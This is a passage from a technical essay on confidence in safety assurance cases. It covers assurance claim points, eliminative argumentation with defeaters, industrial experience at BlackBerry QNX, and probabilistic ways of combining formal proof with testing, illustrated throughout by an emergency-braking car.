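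That may be too lenient. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method with an insulin pump, and one deficit is that patients might alter their pumps. They justify accepting this deficit partly by noting that there are no reports of patients doing so, which is weak evidence unless somebody would have reported it. They also argue that the pump's own checks would probably detect tampering. This is a much better reason, but the pattern would not have required them to give it.

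The same example includes the possibility that a commercial word processor corrupted the pump's design document. This is a real gap in knowledge, but hardly worth investigating. For large safety arguments, Hawkins and colleagues accept that engineers may have to focus on the assertions behind the most important risk reductions.

### Three deficits in the braking car

The link between the proof and the claim that the controller stops the car in time depends on whether the braking model matches the car. The engineers can find the deficit by checking where each number in the proof came from. For example, they might have taken the delay of 0.5 s and the deceleration of 6 m/s² from a supplier's data sheet, when nobody has measured either on a finished car.

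To judge the effect, they can work out how wrong each figure could be before the car needs more than 25 m to stop. The delay can rise to 0.64 s if the deceleration is right, and the deceleration can fall to about 5.35 m/s² if the delay is right. Smaller errors in both figures can also push the stopping distance past 25 m. For example, a delay of 0.6 s with a deceleration of 5.5 m/s² gives 25.9 m. The safety argument is therefore quite sensitive to this deficit.

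The engineers could reduce this deficit by measuring production cars on a track, including heavily loaded ones with worn tyres. They already know that the model is wrong for a wet road (H2), so they need a different fix there, such as having the car limit itself to 44 km/h when its wipers are on. From that speed it can stop within 25 m even if it brakes at only 4 m/s². Brakes will still wear as the cars age, but the engineers might accept that remaining deficit if regular inspections would catch worn brakes before the margin ran out.

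The assurance claim point for the completeness of the hazard list is on the context link to the hazard log. In an example from SCSC's guidance, a side argument supports completeness in two parts, one about hazards known from earlier versions of the system and one about a systematic study of the current version. The known hazards may be enough for a preliminary list, but confidence that the list is complete requires the systematic study.

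For the car, the engineers could read accident reports for similar braking systems and then go through the whole braking manoeuvre, including what happens to the traffic behind. Either step might reveal the danger from the lorry. They could then add an entry to the hazard log and a claim about the danger to the argument.

The remaining deficit is hard to judge. The safety argument is very sensitive to a missing hazard, so the engineers must argue that one is unlikely. Most of their evidence concerns how thorough the analysis was, and a thorough analysis can still miss a hazard.

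The link between the test report and the claim about the detector depends on whether the test encounters match real streets. The engineers can look for a deficit here by comparing the test conditions with the operational profile. Suppose that 92 of the 4,602 test encounters (2 per cent) took place at night, compared with 20 per cent of encounters on real streets.

With the same uniform prior as before, 92 encounters without a failure give 99 per cent confidence only that the detector fails in fewer than 4.8 per cent of night encounters. If it failed that often at night and never by day, it would fail in about 1 in 100 real encounters, roughly ten times the limit the engineers claimed.

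They could run more tests at night, but they would need 4,602 clean night-time encounters to support the original figure for night driving alone. They could instead restrict the claim to daylight, for which the other 4,510 encounters still give 98.9 per cent confidence. But then they would have to stop drivers from relying on the system after dark, or find other evidence that it is safe at night.

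Engineers who judge deficits one at a time can miss a connection between them, so Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether several lines of argument share a deficit. Rain is a good candidate here because it lengthens the stopping distance and may also make pedestrians harder to detect. An assessor who found each effect tolerable on its own could still underestimate the risk on a wet night, when the car might detect a pedestrian late and then take longer to stop.

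### Joining the two arguments again

An assured safety argument keeps the confidence argument separate from the safety argument, so a reader has to consult both to see why a step deserves belief. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, propose recombining the two. They attach an element called a rationale to each step of the main argument. The rationale states why the step's premises justify its claim in that context, and a small confidence argument supports it.

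One example is a claim that a software function works correctly, supported by module tests. The test report might be unreliable, the test method might be too weak, or other testers might have found errors that nobody fixed. The engineers answer each doubt with a confidence claim under the rationale, so readers find the doubts beside the step they apply to.

Jarzębowicz and Wardziński chose this design mainly because confidence depends on context. A test method that works for one software module may be inadequate for another that runs in a concurrent environment, so a general argument for the method does little to show that it is adequate for a particular module. The advantage of keeping the confidence argument separate is that the main argument stays short enough to follow. They also concede that the position of an assurance claim point shows at a glance what kind of assertion is in doubt,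 which their own diagrams do not.

They tried their approach on a published assurance case for an infusion pump, with more than 600 elements. One person reviewed it and another was to verify the findings. The review found 127 defeaters, or specific reasons for doubt. The percentages they report work out to 63 defeaters about inferences, 56 about premises and 8 about context. The most common fault, with 22 instances, was an inference that did not specify everything its premises had to establish. The pump's assurance case was an intentionally incomplete draft, so the total does not indicate how many defeaters reviewers would find in a finished one.

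Jarzębowicz and Wardziński started with a checklist of defeater types from the literature, but the reviewer soon found that searching freely worked better. When they grouped the findings, they were surprised that the categories were much like the three kinds of assurance claim point. This result gives some support to the 2011 scheme, though it comes from a single assurance case.

Neither paper compares the two designs in a trial. The choice probably matters little with software that can show or hide the confidence material, such as Jarzębowicz and Wardziński's. It matters more in a printed safety case, because a separate confidence argument keeps the main one readable but is also easier to skip.

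### Challenging the argument while writing it

Engineers can add a confidence argument to a finished safety case without changing the system. Hawkins (2025) tries to prevent this. He starts from three criticisms by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson: people look for evidence that the system is safe, they write the case after the design is complete, and they treat it as paperwork. He thinks a better process might fix these problems, but new notations won't.

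His method has six stages. Developers write one level of the argument about risk, look for challenges to it, decide how to respond, and carry out the responses before they write the next level. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and after the system enters service, its operators watch for evidence against the case and update it. Because the developers look for challenges during development, they can still change the design.

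People building an assurance argument can respond to a challenge by rebutting it, by changing the system or the argument, or by adding a confidence argument. If the answer depends on how the system is used, they write an operational argument, whose evidence might include training records and audits. They can also arrange to monitor for contrary evidence during use.

In his infusion-pump example, Hawkins questions whether the hazard log is complete and finds that earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions to their materials. He adds this hazard to the log and a claim about it to the argument. He also adds a confidence argument about how people identified the hazards, and a process for users to report new ones.

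The 2011 paper listed five hazards for its pump, including electric shock. The 2025 log omits electric shock at the start and still omits it after Hawkins challenges the log. His example is deliberately simple, and the omission may mean nothing, but an explicit challenge to a list can still leave an obvious gap.

The method is more convincing as a remedy for late paperwork than for confirmation bias, because the developers who want the system to pass also decide which challenges are significant and whether their own rebuttals succeed. Independent review should help, as should Hawkins's advice to keep a record of defeated challenges so that readers can check them. He has not yet shown that the method works in practice, but he plans to apply it to more complex examples and have independent developers assess it.

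### What practitioners do

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. They averaged 16 years in systems assurance, and 9 had worked on assurance cases for the automotive industry. One interviewer asked them how they assessed confidence, whether they had used quantitative methods on a real project, what they did with the results, and what made such assessments difficult. Two analysts independently labelled the transcripts and then discussed their disagreements.

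| Method, as reported to Diemert and colleagues | Participants, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Review by peers or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Examining each reasoning step in turn | 5 |
| Considering the qualities of the people who wrote the case | 5 |
| Separate confidence arguments | 3 |
| Quantitative methods on a real system | 2 |

Only three participants mentioned separate confidence arguments, more than a decade after Hawkins and colleagues proposed them. The true number may be somewhat higher, since the interviewer asked open questions and participants may have forgotten methods they had used. The researchers also recruited through their own professional networks, and Diemert has published on arguing with defeaters, so the figure of 12 could be higher than in the profession at large.

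Most participants thought assessing confidence was worthwhile. Seventeen said it had helped their projects, although three also described projects it had harmed. One participant's company had already produced safety cases for several releases when its engineers began to look systematically for doubts. They found about 25 problems they had not seen before, about 12 of which had no easy fix.

The most common barrier was extra work, which 13 participants mentioned, followed by inadequate guidance, which 12 did. The concern about extra work is plausible, since Diemert and colleagues cite an industrial assurance case with around 500 elements, and a full confidence argument for one that size could need hundreds of assurance claim points. Nine participants also worried about how to trust the confidence assessment.

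Thirteen of the practitioners interviewed had a negative opinion of quantitative methods. One objection was that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers may trust it. Only two interviewees were known to have used such a method on a real system, and neither was among the 13. One was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The interviews therefore show that practitioners distrust these methods but give little evidence of how well the methods work.

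Fourteen participants used the results of confidence assessments to communicate with managers, customers or others with an interest in the system. Only six used them to help decide whether to deploy it.

### No common scale

That decision is difficult because a list of deficits does not show which is worst. In the braking car, the engineers could express the deficit in the proof in metres and the deficit in the tests as a probability, but they had no number for the deficit in the hazard log.

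Suppose a team has time for only one more study before launch. They could measure the brakes on a track, test the detector at night or search for missing hazards. Hawkins and colleagues would have them weigh the cost of each study against the risk, with experts judging the risk. Two competent experts could rank the studies in opposite orders, and the method would provide no way to settle the disagreement. Hawkins and colleagues chose qualitative arguments and leave quantification to those who think it would help.

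A fixed ranking by type of evidence would be simpler, but it would ignore the deficits in a particular proof or test campaign. MOD's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance for British military projects, gives a general order of merit that puts deterministic arguments such as formal proof first, then statistical arguments, then review. An assessor who applied this order to the car would rank the braking proof above the detector tests even on a wet road, where the proof does not apply.

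## Eliminative argumentation: building confidence by removing doubts

The car's engineers have a list of assurance deficits but no common scale for comparing them. Eliminative argumentation is one attempt to make different kinds of evidence comparable. Engineers list defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, and judge each piece of evidence by which doubts it removes. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed the method at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute between 2012 and 2015.

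The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Philosophers call this eliminative induction, and L. Jonathan Cohen later built a theory of probability on it. Confidence comes from removing doubts rather than from collecting favourable results. If one test is enough to rule out a fault, running it another 99 times adds no confidence because it removes no further doubt.

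### Three kinds of doubt

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, write a typical step in an assurance argument as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S, T, … are exceptions called defeaters. The list is open-ended because nobody can name every exception.

An argument adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin illustrates the kinds of defeater: Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is a British citizen.

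- A **rebutting** defeater attacks the claim. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, the claim is false.
- An **undermining** defeater attacks the evidence. If Harry was really born in London, the premise is false, although he may well be British.
- An **undercutting** defeater attacks the inference. If both of Harry's parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, being born there did not make him a citizen.

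Rebutting and undercutting defeaters are easy to confuse. A rebutting defeater, if true, makes the claim false, while an undercutting defeater only removes the reason for believing it, so the claim may still be true. For example, Harry might have become British later by living in the United Kingdom.

One claim about the car is that its detector reports pedestrians in time. "The detector misses most people in dark coats" would rebut this claim. "The test oracle counted late reports as on time" would undermine the test results, and "the testers rarely drove at night" would undercut the inference from those results to the claim. An engineer can use these three kinds of doubt as prompts to look for counterexamples to each claim, flaws in each piece of evidence, and circumstances in which each inference would fail.

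### Counting doubts

If engineers have identified *n* doubts about a claim and removed *i* of them, their confidence in the claim is "*i* out of *n*". Cohen called this a Baconian probability. It is not a fraction, and Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein write it as *i*|*n* in their short 2013 paper *Eliminative Induction* to discourage people from treating it as one. A score of 2|4 differs from 1|2 because two doubts remain in the first case and one in the second. A score of 0|4 means that nobody has yet removed any of the four doubts, not that the claim is false.

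An example in the 2012 report shows the difference from ordinary probability. A program has four blocks of code, and the claim is that no block contains an error so bad that every run through it fails. One successful test passes through three of the blocks, so the score for the rebutting doubts goes from 0|4 to 3|4. If each block has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing such an error, the probability that the program has none was already 0.999⁴, or about 0.996, before the test and is 0.999 afterwards.

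Goodenough and colleagues think the score gives more insight into why the test should increase confidence. This seems true, but someone deciding whether to run the program would also want to know that the errors were unlikely to begin with. Goodenough and colleagues accept in the 2012 report that, for claims such as "the system is safe", people want to know how likely the claim is to be true. They propose putting the probability into the claim and then counting the doubts about the revised claim. The claim about the car's detector already has roughly this form, because it includes a failure limit of 1 in 1,000.

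The program's full score is 4|8, lower than 3|4, because it also includes three undermining doubts and one undercutting doubt. The undermining doubts are that the oracle might be wrong, the test might have used an old version, and the record of which blocks ran might be inaccurate. In the example, nobody has removed any of these. A short logical proof removes the undercutting doubt.

### Nine doubts about the braking car

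Suppose the car's engineers claim that its emergency braking is adequately safe. They have run the proof through a second checker, and a colleague has reviewed recordings of the test encounters. They have also limited the car to 44 km/h when its wipers are on. They have not yet measured the brakes, added night tests, tested for false alarms or searched for more hazards.

| | Doubt | Kind | Evidence or response | Removed? |
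|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller brakes too late after a timely report | Rebutting | The proof | Yes |
| 2 | The checker accepted an invalid proof | Undermining | A second, independent checker | Yes |
| 3 | The braking model does not match the car | Undercutting | Only the supplier's data sheet | No |
| 4 | The detector fails in 1 in 1,000 encounters or more (H1) | Rebutting | 4,602 clean encounters | Yes |
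| 5 | The oracle passed encounters in which the detector failed | Undermining | The review of recordings | Yes |
| 6 | The test encounters do not match real streets | Undercutting | None, and only 2 per cent took place at night | No |
| 7 | The car cannot stop within 25 m on a wet road (H2) | Rebutting | The 44 km/h limit | Yes |
| 8 | The car brakes hard without cause (H3) | Rebutting | None, since every test involved a pedestrian | No |
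| 9 | The hazard log omits a hazard | Undercutting | None | No |

The score is 5|9, with four doubts remaining.

The engineers knew that doubt 7 was correct, so they could not refute it. Goodenough and colleagues say that engineers in this position can either fix the system or change the claim so that the failure no longer matters. The speed limit is a fix, but the engineers could instead have claimed only that the car is safe on dry roads.

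The table puts a proof, a hazard log and a test campaign into one structure. The proof and the tests count only for the doubts they remove, not for being mathematical or numerous. The hazard log removes no doubts itself, but the engineers found doubts 7 and 8 in it, and doubt 9 is about the log.

This helps the engineers decide what to do next. Proving another theorem about the controller would not remove any doubts from the list. Measuring the brakes on a track could remove doubt 3, but the table does not show whether to do that before testing at night.

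### Are all doubts equal?

Doubts 2 and 9 each count as one, although they are very different. Rushby thought an assessor could put the chance of an unsound prover at 1 in 100,000 or less. Nobody has a comparable figure for a missing hazard, but the chance of one is surely much higher for this car, since the log omits the lorry that might hit it from behind.

Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that some defeaters are more likely than others and write that the score should reflect their likelihood or importance, but they leave this to a later report. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) refers to a defeater's probability of elimination, which new evidence against the claim could reduce. Weighting doubts in this way comes close to the probability calculations that other researchers have proposed.

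Engineers also need a way to choose which doubt to investigate first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a systematic way to prioritise defeaters for AI systems. One reason to prioritise is that a doubt may turn out to be correct, and the sooner developers learn this, the less time people may be exposed to the danger.

Another problem is that many doubts are a matter of degree. For example, the braking model will never match the car exactly. Goodenough and Weinstock (2015), in *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, give the example of a triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and a right angle between them. Pythagoras's theorem proves that the third side is 5. But suppose someone measures a physical triangle and is 99 per cent confident that each of these two sides is accurate to within 0.02 and the angle to within one degree. Goodenough and Weinstock calculate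 that the third side is within 0.05 of 5 with 99 per cent confidence, but within 0.02 with only 66 per cent. Whether the proof is good enough depends on how accurate the answer needs to be, and a column of yeses and noes can't show this.

The score also doesn't rise when engineers add evidence against a doubt they have already removed. If 15,000 successful tests remove a doubt, another 15,000 do not change the score. To get credit for more testing, the car's engineers would have to make a stronger claim. For example, about 46,000 encounters without a failure would remove the doubt that the detector fails in at least 1 in 10,000 encounters.

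### Does splitting a doubt change the score?

The score depends on how engineers list the doubts. The program with four blocks has only two paths. If engineers list one doubt for each path instead of one for each block, the same test gives a score of 1|2 instead of 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues reply that one doubt remains either way, and that nobody should compare scores from arguments with different structures.

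Their 2013 paper adds the rule that when engineers split a general doubt into more specific ones, they count only the specific ones. In an example about whether the markings on a medical device's keypad are ambiguous, the diagram contains eight defeaters, but two are general doubts that the other six replace. The engineers have removed four of the six, so the score is 4|6. The remaining doubts are that the people who tried the keypad were not typical users and that they did not use it in typical conditions.

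Under this rule, doubts 2 and 3 replace doubt 1 in the car's table, and doubts 5 and 6 replace doubt 4. The score changes from 5|9 to 3|7, but the same four doubts remain. Goodenough and colleagues say they are mainly interested in this residual doubt and that the denominator matters less.

This is a better measure, but splitting can change it too. Suppose the engineers replace doubt 6 with separate doubts about night, rain and crowded pavements. They now have six remaining doubts instead of four, although they know no more about the car. A team that wanted a good score could split the doubts it had removed and combine those that remained. The list of remaining doubts is useful, but it is hard to see a use for the count.

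### How would anyone know the list is complete?

Goodenough and Weinstock attach three doubts to a proof: it may contain a bug, the model may not be credible, and the theorem may not express the property the engineers care about. The table of nine doubts includes the first two but omits the third, a case of the wrong formalization that Rushby considered the greatest concern.

Adding this doubt lowers the score from 5|9 to 5|10, though nothing about the car has changed. The engineers might remove it by having someone else review the theorem and by running Rushby's checks on the specification. But a team that never thought of the doubt would keep its score of 5|9. A team that thinks of only three doubts and removes them all has a score of 3|3, which the 2012 report calls "total (Baconian) confidence".

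Goodenough and colleagues agree that people can always think of more doubts, which they say most newcomers to the method find disturbing. They respond that engineers already have to decide at some point that they have resolved enough doubts to move on, and that eliminative argumentation makes this decision visible to reviewers. The 2012 report compares the problem to hazard analysis, which is also unlikely to find every hazard.

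In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that listing doubts merely replaces the question of whether the subclaims support the claim with the question of whether any doubts are missing. Engineers need another argument to answer that. If someone doubts that a list of a component's failure modes is complete, the engineers might reply that experienced people drew it up using a systematic method. Some doubt would remain, and the engineers should report it as a risk. This is reasonable, but engineers already give the same answer about hazard logs, so the method has not made the problem any smaller.

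Checklists may help a little. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories, including logical fallacies, with more defeaters expected to be added over time. However, Jarzębowicz and Wardziński's reviewer did better without a checklist.

Better records would at least let an assessor see how hard a team had looked for defeaters. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers still document defeaters inconsistently, which makes it easier to game an audit and project false confidence. They propose a standard card for each defeater that records who found it and how, how severe it is, and why the team dismissed or accepted it. They have tried the cards on two examples but have not yet tested them with users.

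### The method in use at BlackBerry QNX

The most detailed account of the method's results comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, Hobbs (2019) reports that the company prepared assurance cases for this system in six different years between 2010 and 2016. Each time, it wrote one version in GSN for the auditors, who were satisfied, and another as a Bayesian belief network (a diagram of linked probabilities) to convince its own safety engineers.

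For the 2018 certification, the engineers added the three kinds of doubt to their GSN argument and dropped the Bayesian version. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. They could fix some immediately, but others would take longer and led to thirteen formal requests to the certification body. In such a request, the company admits that it does not yet comply with part of a standard and sets out a plan to comply.

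Hobbs describes three of the problems. Programmers had to publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submitted a change for review. They did so the first time, but not always when they resubmitted the code after corrections. The company sent its customers regular bulletins about bugs that might affect safety, but sometimes sent them late. It also tested the system by deliberately injecting faults, but the injected faults did not truly represent the random errors that occur in the field.

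He thinks the engineers found these problems because they had changed the question. For earlier cases, they had asked programmers whether they followed a process, and the programmers said yes. This time they asked, "Can you think of any example of process X not being completely followed?" Some programmers had worried about the code checks for a while but had never thought their concerns serious enough to report.

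This is the company's own account, and there was no comparison group. A fresh look by any method might have found some of the same problems, and Hobbs says an ordinary audit could have found all three of his examples. Still, nobody had noticed the problems in six earlier assurance cases for the same product, so the new question probably helped. The unnamed company with a similar story in the interviews by Diemert, Shortt and Weber may well be QNX, so it would be unwise to count the two reports as separate successes.

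Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, adds an example from his industrial work. He and his colleagues found doubts while preparing an assurance case, and these doubts delayed the deployment of a high-risk piece of infrastructure. He describes the *i*-of-*n* score as an extension to eliminative argumentation. QNX did not use numbers in its new approach either. The reports of success therefore support searching for doubts, but they provide no evidence that counting them is useful.

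### Tracking confidence as evidence arrives

The original method cannot represent a doubt that engineers have partly removed. Diemert and colleagues address this in their 2023 paper with four levels of confidence that a doubt is resolved: unknown, low, moderate and high. Engineers write rules stating which combinations of evidence justify each level, and why.

In their simplest example, the doubt is that a sorting routine has a defect. The engineers plan three kinds of evidence: a code inspection, unit tests and a formal proof. If the inspection and tests are satisfactory, one rule allows only moderate confidence, because they cannot show that the routine has no defects. A second rule allows high confidence once the engineers also have the proof. Until then, the argument shows the proof as unavailable, so readers can see how confident the engineers are now and what would make them more confident.

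A longer example draws on experience with an air traffic control system that Raytheon Canada developed. Controllers give each aircraft an identifying code. If two aircraft in the same airspace have the same code, the software might display one aircraft's altitude as the other's. The engineers argue that the system detects duplicate codes quickly, citing software tests, simulations and past field data. One doubt is that the simulations covered too few conditions. The engineers have evidence that the simulations reflect real operations, but no analysis showing that they include the known hazardous scenarios. The rule therefore allows only low confidence in the simulations, so the engineers cannot have high confidence that the system detects duplicates, or that it deals with aircraft that arrive with a code already in use.

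The car's engineers could write similar rules for doubt 3. Confidence that the braking model matches the car might be rated low with only the supplier's data sheet, moderate with measurements on one new car, and high with measurements on several worn and heavily loaded cars. The engineers would do best to agree on the rules before anyone takes the measurements, when they are less tempted to fit the rules to the results.

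The levels are still a matter of judgement, and two teams could write different rules for the same evidence. Diemert and colleagues say that researchers are still studying how to combine different degrees of confidence.

### A positive argument with doubts attached

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, prefer to start with an argument that the system is safe and then challenge it. Anyone can attach a defeater to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". They call these exploratory defeaters.

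While a defeater is open, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on that one, up to the top of the argument, count as unsupported. The engineers investigate the defeater. If it is wrong, they refute it and can keep it as a comment for later readers. If it is right, they change the argument or the system, or accept the flaw as a residual risk and explain why it is tolerable.

In one example, an electrician has installed a new light. The positive argument is that the light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring are OK. Someone objects that any of the three might soon fail. Evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED answers the objection for the bulb but not for the switch or the wiring. The original claim turns out to be too weak, and it is revised to say that the light works now and will continue to work for a specified time.

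Bloomfield and colleagues can also express an eliminative argument inside a positive one, using what they call an exact defeater. This is the negation of a claim, so refuting it establishes the claim. For the claim "the light is OK", the exact defeater is "the light is not OK". The engineers list the possible causes (a faulty bulb, a faulty switch and faulty wiring) and refute each one.

They warn that negative arguments can lead to a fallacy called denying the antecedent. The light will not work if the bulb, the switch or the wiring is faulty, but it does not follow that the light will work if all three are fine, because there might be a power cut. That conclusion requires the further premise that nothing else can go wrong, and the positive argument needs the same premise. Turning an argument into its negative therefore does not solve the problem of completeness, although it may make engineers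 think harder about what is missing.

The main advantage of a fully eliminative argument is that nobody can leave out the search for doubts, because the argument consists of little else. Engineers also have to say what each piece of evidence is for. However, the argument can be harder to read, because readers have to keep track of whether it is positive or negative. In a positive argument, a light needs a good bulb, switch *and* wiring to work, whereas in a negative one, a bad bulb, switch *or* wiring is enough to make it fail.

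A positive argument explains more directly why the system should work. For the car's controller, "it stops in 23.0 m and has 25 m" is clearer than a refutation of every way it might fail to stop. Software can hide the defeaters from assessors who want to see only the finished argument. Shankar, a colleague of Bloomfield's team, holds that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". However, a team in a hurry may attach very few defeaters, which would make its argument look tidier.

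Bloomfield and colleagues also avoid the score's worst feature. With a score of 5|9, the car's engineers might feel more than halfway done, and they could raise the score by finding and removing trivial doubts. Under the 2024 rules, the claim that the car is adequately safe stays unsupported until the engineers have refuted each of the four remaining doubts or explained why they can accept it.

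## How much a test campaign adds to a proof

The car's engineers could refute every doubt on their list and still have no figure for how likely the car is to fail. To calculate one, they would have to combine two different kinds of claim. A proof supports the claim that a program never fails in some particular way, while a test campaign supports the claim that it fails rarely. If the program never fails, it also fails rarely, and the tests were unnecessary. But if the proof is misleading, perhaps because the specification was wrong, the engineers can't tell from it how often the program fails.

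The car's proof covers the controller, and its tests cover the detector. To see what tests add to a proof of the same program, suppose the engineers also test the controller in 4,602 emergency stops, again without a failure.

### The probability of perfection

In 2000, Bev Littlewood proposed a way to connect the two claims, and Rushby later applied it to formal proof. An assessor asks how probable it is that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in operation, rather than how often it fails. Perfection requires the right requirements as well as correctness, because a program can correctly meet requirements that are wrong.

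Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that similar engineers might have written for the same task using similar methods. The probability of perfection is the share of those programs that would never fail. Nobody can count these programs, but the definition gives assessors a specific quantity to estimate.

The probability that the program fails on a randomly chosen demand is then

P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect).

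A perfect program does not fail, so the first product is zero. The probability that an imperfect program fails is unknown, but it cannot exceed 1. Therefore

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect).

An assessor who is 99.9 per cent sure that a program is perfect can claim a probability of failure on demand of at most 1 in 1,000 without running any tests. This bound is very cautious because it assumes that an imperfect program fails on every demand. Tests can lower the bound by showing that the program, even if imperfect, does not fail often.

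Perfection is most useful for predictions about long periods. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the probability of surviving *n* demands as

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ,

where *p* is the probability that the program has no faults and *q* is the probability that it fails on a given demand if it has some. The second part shrinks as *n* grows, but *p* does not. A program that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands has about a 1-in-22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 of them. A program with a 99 per cent chance of being perfect has at least a 99 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 demands, or a billion.

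Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aviation certification works. Meeting more of the DO-178C objectives can make assessors more confident that the software has no faults, though it does not measure a failure rate. Regulators also want some protection in case the software does have faults, and flights without a failure help provide it. On worst-case assumptions, a record of such flights gives useful extra protection if it is at least about a tenth as long as the period ahead. An aircraft type may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, while its fleet may eventually make 100 million or more. The test flights can therefore support only the first few months of operation with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they support a longer period with a larger fleet, and the process repeats.

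Rushby and colleagues presented this account only as a hypothesis. They proposed to check it by asking certifiers, for example, how many of 100 systems that had met a group of objectives would ever fail because of a certain kind of flaw. The account also implies that the evidence for safety is weakest when the first passengers fly.

### A budget for the proof

How small could the probability of imperfection be for a program with a formal proof? Rushby's figures for wrong formal statements, gaps in the analysis and an unsound prover give a total of

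0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00021,

or about 1 in 4,800. The sum is an upper limit whether or not the three problems tend to occur together. On these figures, replacing the prover with a flawless one would reduce the total by only 5 per cent.

Rushby says he cannot suggest specific contributions for each hazard, only their likely relative importance. His figure for the formal statements assumes that engineers have challenged them thoroughly, and his figure for gaps assumes testing and other scrutiny, so the budget already accounts for a test campaign. The budget is also for backup software. A system without a backup might need a probability of imperfection of 1 in a million or less, and he leaves open whether anyone could credibly claim that.

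A perfect program is also defined as having the right requirements, but the budget includes no probability that they are wrong. Rushby leaves that possibility to the rest of the safety case, so 0.00021 is a probability of imperfection only for an assessor who is already sure of the requirements. A few years later, Littlewood and Rushby gave 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 as a credible range for the probability of imperfection. They used 1 in 100 in their example because nobody had experience of making such assessments.

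Taken at face value, a figure of 0.00021 would make the proof of the controller better evidence than 4,602 clean stops, which support a limit of only 1 in 1,000. A figure of 1 in 100 would make the proof much worse evidence than the stops. Choosing between 0.00021 and 1 in 100 requires judgement, since the choice can't be settled from the proof itself.

### Two legs that might share a mistake

Some British standards ask for more than one argument leg, or separate line of support, for the same claim. A 1997 defence standard suggested one leg based on proof and another on statistical testing. The hope is that each leg will make up for the other's weaknesses.

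Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, work out what the combination could achieve. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the specification is wrong. There is also a 0.1 chance that the assumptions behind the tests are wrong, for example because the test cases do not match real use. Even if those assumptions are right, the number of tests leaves a doubt of 0.1. The doubts about the claim are then at most:

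- with the proof alone, 0.1;
- with the tests alone, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19;
- with both, 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019.

Confidence is 90 per cent with the proof alone, 81 per cent with the tests alone and 98.1 per cent with both. The combined figure comes from multiplying the two doubts, 0.1 and 0.19, which is valid only if the two sets of assumptions are independent. If they were always wrong together, the doubt with both would be 0.1, the same as with the proof alone, and the tests would have added nothing.

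Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is unlikely. Engineers who discover that their tests did not match real use may reasonably wonder whether they also misunderstood the requirements when they wrote the specification. Even a large, competitive community can share mistakes. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study that found more than a century of overconfidence in physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light.

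### Littlewood and Wright's model

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a model to study this dependence. It is a Bayesian belief network with six variables:

- *Z*: whether the specification is correct
- *O*: whether the test oracle is correct
- *S*: the system's true probability of failure on demand
- *V*: whether verification against the specification succeeds
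- *T*: whether the tests reveal any failures
- *C*: whether the assessor accepts the claim, here that *S* is no more than 1 in 1,000

Arrows show direct influence. *Z* has arrows to *S*, *O* and *V*, because a wrong specification can lead to a worse system, a wrong oracle and a misleading verification. The system's quality affects both kinds of evidence, so *S* has arrows to *V* and *T*. The oracle affects the test results, so *O* has an arrow to *T*. *V* and *T* have arrows to *C*.

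In the car example, one mistake can undermine both the proof and the tests. Suppose the detector measures distance from a camera behind the windscreen, 2.5 m behind the front bumper, but whoever wrote the specification thought it measured from the bumper. A pedestrian reported at 25 m is then only 22.5 m from the bumper, and the car needs 23.0 m to stop. The proof still succeeds, because the car stops within 25 m of where it received the report. If the testers take their oracle from the specification, they will pass every run in which the car stops within 25 m, so the tests succeed too. Testers who put a dummy on the track and check whether the car hits it would find the mistake on the first run.

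Littlewood and Wright make the cautious assumptions that any system passes verification against a wrong specification and passes its tests when the oracle is wrong. They also assume that the test cases match real use perfectly, which they admit is unrealistic.

In their first worked case, the assessor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the specification is wrong. The system has a 50 per cent chance of being perfect if the specification is right, and a 20 per cent chance if the specification is wrong. If the system is imperfect, the assessor expects it to fail on about 1 in 1,000 demands, though the true figure could be higher or lower. Verification is infallible when the specification is right, so only a perfect system can pass in that case. The system passes verification and then 4,602 tests.

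The table shows the probability of each situation before the evidence, and how much of that probability is compatible with the evidence.

| Situation | Before the evidence | Left if the oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong | Left if the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification right, system perfect | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Specification right, system imperfect | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
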